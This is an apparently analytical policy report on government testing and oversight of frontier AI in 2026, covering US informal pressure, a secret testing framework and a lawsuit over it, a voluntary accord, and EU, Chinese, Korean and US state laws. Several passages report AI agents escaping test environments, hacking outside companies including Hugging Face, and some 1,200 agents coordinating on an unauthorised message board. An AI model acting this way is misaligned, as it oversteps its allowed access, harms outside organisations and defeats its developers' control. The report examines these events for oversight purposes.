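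One can also read these events as cooperation between parties that wanted roughly the same thing. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", and it launched the model widely in about the time it had hoped. Axios reported that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the export order cannot explain why those talks began. Anthropic had voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview in April, so it needed little persuading that a model of this kind should go to a small group first.

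The two readings lead to different predictions only when a request would be very expensive for a company, and no such case is public. A 13-day delay is minor for a company that can sell to 20 customers in the meantime. Excluding Britain probably lost OpenAI and Anthropic some goodwill but hardly any sales. The evidence shows that companies will follow an informal request they dislike when they lose little by doing so, but not that they would hold a model back for six months. The closest thing to a harder case came in the spring, when the government wanted a company to give up customers rather than delay them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview from roughly 50 companies to 120.

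### What gives a request force

The evidence is stronger for export controls than for any other source of pressure. The government had just used them against Anthropic, and they took effect at once. They also directly affect foreign testing, because giving a model to British officials means giving it to foreign nationals. No reporter has found that an official threatened OpenAI with such an order, but OpenAI could hardly have overlooked the possibility. Its request came less than two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline.

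Segerson and Miceli's model helps explain why this threat is so strong. An export order can target only the company that refuses, while a law would apply to the whole industry. Suppose, for illustration, that a delay would cost the company $50 million and an export order would cost it $1 billion. If cooperating brings no other benefit, the company should accept the delay if refusing would raise the chance of an order by at least five percentage points, because 0.05 × $1 billion is $50 million. The company can make this calculation even if the government never makes an explicit threat. The government also does not need to persuade Congress, so the threat can be more immediate than that of a law.

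Government contracts are another possible source of pressure. On June 5 a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House. A developer that sells to the government could plausibly worry that refusing a test would also put its contracts at risk, but there is little evidence of this. The directive concerned limits on use, and the administration had not publicly tied funding or contracts to testing when Campus Technology wrote about the framework in August.

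Fear of a new law may have encouraged companies to help design the voluntary scheme, especially in May, when officials were still arguing about whether to make it mandatory. That fear explains less about what happened afterwards. The signed order disclaimed licensing, and during the export dispute Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A company that wants such a law has less reason to go along with informal requests in order to avoid one.

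Customers might eventually add their own pressure. Kumesh Aroomoogan, who runs the AI company ZeroDrift, told PYMNTS for *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* that once one bank asks whether a model has gone through federal testing, every supplier's security questionnaire will include the question. This is a prediction by someone whose business may benefit, and it would not explain why companies agreed to the requests of summer 2026.

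An informal government request is difficult to challenge. Lutnick signed the export order against Anthropic and cited the laws behind it, so Anthropic at least knew who had made the decision and under what powers. With GPT-5.6, the White House denied making any decision. A business left off the list of early customers had no published criteria to consult and no procedure for appeal. If it complained, OpenAI could point to the government's request, and officials could reply that the release was OpenAI's choice.

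## Secrecy, a signed accord and a reporting demand in Washington, June to December 2026

While federal officials were influencing who could use new American models, they published little about how they tested them. In June 2026 they reportedly told the US centre to pause its public reports, and in August the White House finished its testing framework but kept it private. That autumn the White House turned to how companies supervise themselves. It obtained a voluntary safety accord on September 29, and on October 9 its new Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting incidents was not optional. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

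### What stopped in June

On June 9, a week after the president signed his order on frontier models, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing.

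The centre published some of its work in the second half of 2026, so an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), was too broad in saying that it had "stopped publishing its research" by November. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17; the Chinese company Z.ai had released the model a week after the Journal's report. Six days later the centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. NIST's list of the centre's publications also has an entry for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and two newer guidance documents, one of them a draft.

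None of the entries since June is a report on an American model, but such reports were already rare. So the main effect of the pause was to remove the prospect of fuller reporting on American models, just as officials began asking companies to limit the release of those models.

Reports on Chinese models still include American ones for comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over the simulated company network "The Last Ones", while the American models most capable at hacking averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

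The public can learn something from these comparisons about how well American models can attack, but nothing about how well their safeguards work, because the testers had switched those safeguards off. The assessment did include the Chinese model's safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### The security case for silence

The administration had a plausible reason for caution, since a detailed report might show attackers which tasks a model does well and which requests get past its safeguards. According to the Journal, the pause came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons.

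This reasoning applies best to unrepaired flaws. It applies less well to overall scores, and it does not explain why the centre could publish reports on Chinese models. According to the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both models will help develop attacks on software. GLM-5.2 was already free to download, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's files four days after the assessment appeared. If officials had worried only about helping attackers, they would have had good reason to withhold these reports too.

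Confidentiality may explain part of the difference. An American company that gives the centre an unreleased model can ask it to protect trade secrets, whereas Z.ai gave the centre nothing in confidence. The centre's mandate also includes assessing the AI of "adversary" countries and promoting American standards. Reports that a Chinese model is behind its American rivals serve both purposes.

On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the pause in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. Budd (2026) accepted that the National Security Agency should help test models, but asked the White House to let the centre's research be published "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. In August, lawmakers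 criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI, according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

### A framework for participants only

The June order gave officials until the start of August to create a voluntary framework for early access to models. On August 3 a White House official said that the framework had been finished on time, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. The official acknowledged this distinction but said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

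The order requires the framework to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insider leaks, intellectual property and non-disclosure. The framework should also deal with the "trusted partners" who receive a model early. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official gave no details of the measurements the government would use or how it would report results.

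Officials went through the framework with companies, including Nvidia, on August 4, and the discussion touched on open models. Companies that were not invited did not learn what the framework said. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the talks who said the White House did not plan to publish it and would give details only to participating companies. Outsiders could not tell whether a foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner. That question became pressing in September, when American officials wanted Britain to wait for new models.

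The order does not require the White House to publish the framework. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that secrecy makes it harder for an uninvited company to decide whether to take part. A small developer whose next model might pass the hacking threshold would want to know, before handing it to the government, who could see its files, what would happen after a leak and whether it could leave the scheme. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft and helped to shape these terms, so they could plan for them.

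Critics feared that the secrecy would affect competition. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported their warning that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know the evaluation criteria or who the trusted partners were.

Twenty-eight organisations asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Their letter, ARI (2026), accepts that some portions might have to stay confidential but asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It warns that sharing these only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. The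 signatories also argued that Congress needed the document because it was considering its own rules for frontier models.

### The lawsuit for the framework

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The act requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. The group sent requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal authority for the programme, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold.

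Protect Democracy asked for faster handling of its records request because companies were releasing new models every few weeks or months. On August 17 the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The Treasury and the export-control bureau missed the ten-day legal deadline for answering the request for faster handling. The science office asked the group to submit its request by another route. On September 1, having received no records, the group sued all four bodies.

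Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secrecy blocks the ordinary ways of holding a government to account, because Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and a company refused access to a model cannot find out why. It calls the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime", which is contestable because companies can legally decline to take part. But its argument about access does not depend on that description, since a customer left off a list of trusted partners is affected even if the developer joined willingly.

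The suit also covers GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched on July 14 under the same order. Officials had not named the participating companies or the statute behind the programme. Protect Democracy says the clearinghouse relies on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if it was not renewed. The group argued that Congress was deciding whether to extend liability protection for a programme it could not examine. Officials have a good reason to keep a list of unrepaired flaws secret, but that reason does not apply to the programme's legal basis.

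The White House science office released the first records within two weeks of the suit: 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases.

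The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the cyber director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The rules therefore remain undisclosed despite the suit. The Freedom of Information Act still lets outsiders challenge government secrecy in court, but it does not cover private companies, so nobody could use it when Google would not name the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

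The table sets out what the public can learn about the main parts of the American system.

| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Early-access framework | The June order and officials' general remarks | The text and terms of participation |
| Hacking benchmark | That it exists and is classified | The tasks and the threshold for coverage |
| Trusted partners | That participants may receive models early | The full list and the criteria for choosing them |
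| Chinese models | The centre's assessments, with scores and methods | Some private test questions |
| American models | Company reports and scores used for comparison | The centre's own full assessments since June |

### A small centre with changing leadership

The US centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. That is little for a body expected to test the models of at least five American developers as well as Chinese ones. OpenAI, whose models it tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want this because an underfunded tester is likely to take longer and find less.

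The centre also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

Control was moving towards the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to help manage the centre, a senior official in his department told The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), in which Reuters relayed The Information's report. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White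 House office.

A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. OpenAI's experience lends this some support. When the company was preparing to release GPT-5.6, it had to deal with the cyber director's office, the science office and Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to approve. A single line of command might have been quicker. Supporters of the move also hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

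Critics worry that political officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy for such powerful institutions. The centre never had a court's independence, because it belonged to a department whose secretary promotes American business. But until 2026 its testers were somewhat separate from the officials who negotiate with companies over releases.

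That distance has shrunk most for Cairncross. His office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 and, according to Politico, asked developers to keep new models from Britain. He reportedly helped to order the pause in the centre's reports, and his office refused to release documents about the framework. If he also manages the testers, he can influence a finding, a request based on it and what the public learns about both. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change without reports on American models.

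### The accord of September 29

After several reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control, the president then asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord, the Associated Press reported. The accord's steps include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These steps concern how a company is run, unlike the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, which were mostly about testing models and publishing the results.

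Internal controls are a company's own procedures for preventing and catching mistakes, such as limits on what an agent can reach during a test or a rule about who may approve a release. They can work well, but outsiders usually can't see whether staff follow them. The summer's incidents suggested that several companies needed better controls. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 scored zero on internal audit, so a sincere effort to improve could make a real difference.

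An outside auditor could check the controls, but the value of the audit depends on its terms. An auditor who may read only documents chosen by the company will miss more than one who can interview staff and inspect test records. The standard the auditor applies and who receives the report also matter. Financial auditors work to published accounting rules, and investors in a listed company can read their opinions. An AI auditor who reports privately to the company would help its managers but tell the public very little.

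A board committee gives particular directors responsibility for safety, which makes it harder for executives to claim that nobody told the board about a problem. But directors work for the company, and a committee may have to weigh the cost of delaying a profitable model against harm to people who are not the company's customers. The committee's influence depends on whether it can stop a release or only give advice.

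The accord is morally but not legally binding. A company that ignored it might be embarrassed or lose favour in Washington, but would not break a law. In this respect the accord is no stronger than the promises of 2023. A company can also hide a weak internal control more easily than a missing safety report.

By early November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. The White House said the president had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. The public cannot learn from either step whether a company has appointed an auditor.

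### The antitrust risk

Companies that cooperate on safety also face a legal risk. On September 18, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported that month.

American antitrust law generally lets a company independently delay its own product, but rivals may break the law if they agree to delay together, because customers lose the competition between them. The subscribers therefore have to show that the executives made an agreement, not just that they expressed similar views in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not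 wait for one.

The suit concerns support for a slowdown, not the accord, and the accord's known steps carry less antitrust risk. If each company hires its own auditor, customers can still choose between competing products. A shared release timetable would be much harder to defend. A government can lower the risk by dealing with each company separately, as the US centre did in its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But separate, confidential agreements are harder for outsiders to compare, so an arrangement that protects companies from antitrust claims may leave the public knowing less.

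### "Not optional"

On October 9, after incidents at Anthropic, the Super Intelligence Force said that incident reporting was not optional. In late July, according to Rozen, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had already reported that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta disclosed a breach of its own in early August.

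The demand came without penalties or a stated legal basis. A company might still decide to report an incident, because it could reasonably expect officials to act against it in some way if it didn't. In June, the administration had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market with an export order, which according to Protect Democracy gave the company 90 minutes to comply. But this kind of pressure is unpredictable, and it would work only if the government learned of the incident from someone else.

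Companies had been fairly open about the summer's incidents without being compelled. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, explaining why the company's safeguards had failed and what it planned to change. The same day, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis at OpenAI's invitation. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

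Protect Democracy contrasts that openness with the government's secrecy. The public received two detailed accounts within about six weeks of the attack, but outside researchers could not find out whether the federal framework tests for such behaviour. The comparison favours OpenAI somewhat, because Hugging Face was an outside victim and could have disclosed the attack itself. Reporting rules matter more when an agent misbehaves entirely within its developer's systems, where nobody else may notice.

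The US centre has since published a document on key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and testing. It may help companies that want to respond well, but the centre's mandate is to develop guidelines and voluntary standards, so the document does not add a penalty to the October demand, which has none.

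## What laws can compel that invitations cannot

The White House named no penalty when it demanded incident reports in October 2026. The European Union, China, South Korea and three American states have laws with penalties, but few of those laws give officials the right to test a model. California makes companies publish documents and report incidents, and Illinois will make them undergo outside audits. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand access to a model. China requires an assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public.

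### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's order. The European Commission can raise or lower that figure as the technology changes, and can add a model to the class because of its abilities, its number of users or the tools it can access.

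Under Article 55 these companies must evaluate their models by up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, and record the results. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The companies run the tests themselves, so Article 55 alone doesn't give government testers access to the models.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence of three powers the AI Office has to check a company's work. It can request documents under Article 91 and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

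The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to consult a board of national representatives before evaluating a model. The office can then test the model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the company is complying if the documents were insufficient. Its request must give a legal basis, reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusal. The office can ask for access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Article 92 does not mention helpful-only models, but its wording is broad enough for officials to ask for one. A company might contest that request.

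A company that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Companies can show that they comply with their legal duties by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. Those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way. Under the code's safety chapter, a company gives the AI Office a report on a new model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The company also brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The public may see only a summary of the report. OpenAI,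 Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The amendments also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI products built on a model from the same company (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so one office can follow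 a problem from the model into the chatbot.

### The first use of the EU's powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reported on September 1, 2026 that the requests went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, who represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. He had found the office very cooperative before the requests.

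On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing AFP).

The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into outside organisations. It had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). An institute that relies on invitations can also find voluntary disclosures insufficient, but it cannot compel companies to provide more.

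The Act may not cover these incidents. The agents were still in testing when they escaped, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law applies to models at that stage. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree on the answer. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, a model's life starts with its main training run, and companies should manage systemic risk throughout it.

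Pre-deployment tests raise the same doubt. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reads the new powers as letting the Commission evaluate models before release. But if the exemption in Article 2 applies, the AI Office would have to wait until the model was on sale. British testers who had the company's consent would then see the model before the AI Office, despite the Office's legal powers.

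None of these reports mentions a fine or an evaluation under Article 92. Draft procedural rules would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). So far the EU has used its powers to obtain documents that the companies presumably already had.

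### China's filing system and Korea's new law

China is the clearest case of a government check before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can also inspect a service, require its provider to explain the training data and how the system works, and suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

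A technical standard published in 2024 sets out what an assessment involves. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model must answer 90% of those acceptably. The company also needs a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. Another list contains questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese politics and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

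The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator was also testing models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, asking them batches of questions to see whether the answers embodied "core socialist values". The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, but not their scores.

China's system shows that a state can make testing a condition of launch without stopping an industry, since Chinese companies now produce the best open-weight models. It is much weaker evidence on whether compulsion makes models safe from the dangers the British and American institutes worry about. Eight of the 31 risks concern political content, and most of the rest concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. GLM-5.2, made by a Chinese company subject to these rules, still helped American testers develop attacks on software.

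South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires developers of the largest systems, defined by government decree as those trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, keep a process for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials into the company's offices and order the company to correct the problem.

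A company that defies such an order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, though the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted. A frontier developer spends far more than that on a single test. Korean officials have a right to inspect that British officials lack, but a large company could treat the fine as a minor expense. A company that wants to do business in Korea may still take the ministry's order seriously.

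### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly compels disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release. In the report, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

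These duties would have changed the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google published its model card late but broke no deadline in its voluntary promises. Today, a company that published as late for a frontier model covered by SB 53 could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it could still comply by reporting that no outsider had tested the model. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe what they removed and why.

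California law requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. Neither state's law gives officials a general right to run their own tests on an unreleased model.

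Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

An auditor can compare a company's claims with its records, which a reader of a published framework can't do. If a framework promises to test every model for biological risks, the auditor could look for each test's date, results and approval. Companies scored poorly on internal audit in 2025, so even this checking could reveal many problems. An audit of procedures may still miss a dangerous ability that nobody at the company thought to test for.

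### Subpoenas under a consumer law

The US government can also compel evidence under laws that predate AI. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies in an inquiry that began in the summer. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

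The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company ignores a subpoena, the agency can ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that defies the order risks contempt of court. A subpoena is therefore much firmer than the October demand for incident reports. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and require changes to how it designs its models.

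The FTC's power to act against deception might also give some voluntary promises legal effect. The agency has long taken action against companies that broke their own privacy policies, reasoning that customers relied on them. If a company falsely told customers that it tested every model before release, it could face a similar case. No case over an AI safety promise has yet settled how far this reasoning goes. A vague promise to consider outside testing "as appropriate" would also be hard to call false.

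A subpoena produces documents and testimony about what a company did, usually after something has gone wrong, so it is a poor way to find out what a new model can do. The FTC also keeps most of what it collects confidential while it investigates, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case or reaches a settlement.

### One model, four systems

Suppose an American company with a turnover of €20 billion plans to release a model on March 1, 2027. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model can break into well-defended networks, but the company's own tests did not detect this. The company does not want outside testing and refuses whatever it lawfully can.

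The UK institute asks for three weeks with a helpful-only version. The company declines and breaks no law. After March 1 the institute can open an ordinary account, but the public version's filters may hide the ability it is looking for.

In the United States, the company neither asks whether its model passes the classified hacking threshold nor offers the government its 30 days. The June order sets no penalty for this, but officials who suspected the truth could turn to export controls, as they did with Anthropic. The company might therefore lose nothing by refusing, or it might lose most of its foreign sales, and it has no published rule for predicting which.

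The EU has the most explicit powers. The company should have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that training would pass 10²⁵ operations, and it must evaluate the model for systemic risks. If it signed the code of practice, it must also give the AI Office a report by the time of release. If the report's section on hacking is thin, the office can request the underlying records. If those are insufficient, it can consult the national board and demand access to the model. If the company refuses, it risks a fine of up to €600 million and an order to withdraw the model. But these steps could easily take months, during which customers, including criminals, could be using the model. The company could also postpone its European launch, which would weaken the EU's leverage over it.

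The Illinois law will be two months old on March 1, and its first audits will take place in 2028. An auditor might then find that the company had skipped a hacking test it promised to run. Whether the auditor would also discover the model's hacking ability depends on whether the audit involves testing the model or only reading about it.

The order changes if the company is willing to cooperate. The UK institute would probably learn the most, and soonest, because it has the staff and simulated networks to measure the ability before release. The EU has an advantage when a company refuses, but even then that advantage may come too late to prevent the release.

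The table adds the other laws for comparison.

| | Who can demand access | When | What refusal costs | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nobody; the institute can ask | Before or after release | No legal penalty | What the institute decides to publish |
| US review | Nobody; agencies can ask | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No penalty under the June order; export controls are a possible threat | Very little |
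| European Union | The AI Office | After release; lawyers dispute its reach before then | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal | Possibly a summary of the company's report |
| Illinois | An independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 | Breach of state law | The company's safety framework |
| California and New York | Nobody; companies must disclose and report | At release (California) and after incidents | Up to $1 million per violation in California, or for a first violation in New York | Safety frameworks, and in California a report on each new model |
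| China | The internet regulator | Before public launch and afterwards | No lawful launch; possible suspension | Which services have completed the process |
| South Korea | The science ministry, for documents and inspections | When it suspects a violation | Up to 30 million won for defying an order | Little |

### The case against compulsion

Opponents of compulsory testing can point to how long the European law took. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. By then the UK institute had been testing unreleased models for more than two years. Even some supporters of regulation share this concern. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello, because they move slowly relative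 to AI.

Legislation is slow, which is a reason to start early and keep technical detail out of the statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute. In June 2026, American officials moved from a voluntary order to export controls within days. They could act that fast because they already had a law to use, but it was written for another purpose, and the result was unpredictable for everyone involved.

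Regulators may also lack people who know how to test a model. A frontier developer can pay its engineers far more than a public body can, and a right of access is of little use if the regulator's staff don't know what to ask for. The AI Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing only around the time its enforcement powers began. But testing by consent doesn't produce experts either. The US centre has relied on companies' consent since it was founded and remains small. Article 92 partly addresses the problem in the EU by letting the Commission send outside specialists to test models. Britain could give the UK institute a right of access while keeping its existing staff.

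A stronger objection is that compulsion would make companies defensive. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers far more help than any law required, and fixed flaws that the testers found. If every finding could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers might take over dealing with testers from its engineers and hand over only what the request specified.

There is some evidence that legal duties and voluntary cooperation can coexist. OpenAI was subject to the AI Act's duties from August 2025 and to SB 53 from January 2026, and at the end of 2026 it was still letting British testers use its models with safeguards disabled. But the UK institute cannot fine anyone, and a company might be much more guarded with the AI Office, which can. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by penalising refusal and false statements heavily while giving companies time to fix flaws that testers find. Under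 Denmark's energy agreements, firms similarly lost their tax rebate for failing to act on an audit, not for what it found.

Tests written into law can also go out of date. China's standard sets a fixed list of risks and pass marks, and a company can train its model to pass without making it safer in other ways. The hacking challenges that no model could solve in 2024 would be almost useless to an official now. The EU has mostly avoided this problem by requiring evaluation with current methods and leaving the details to the code of practice. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a cruder measure, because a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one, but the Commission can adjust it without new legislation.

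A law that let officials block any model they called dangerous could help them punish a company they disliked. The events of 2026 make this a serious concern, but they happened without a testing law. A statute could require officials to give reasons and let companies appeal. OpenAI had neither protection when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Amodei's proposal and the bills in Congress

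*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out by Anthropic's chief executive at the end of November 2026, proposes a federal law based on risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. He wants "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", according to Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The tests would cover biology, hacking, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block a release, or even a company's internal use of a model, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent secretive decisions.

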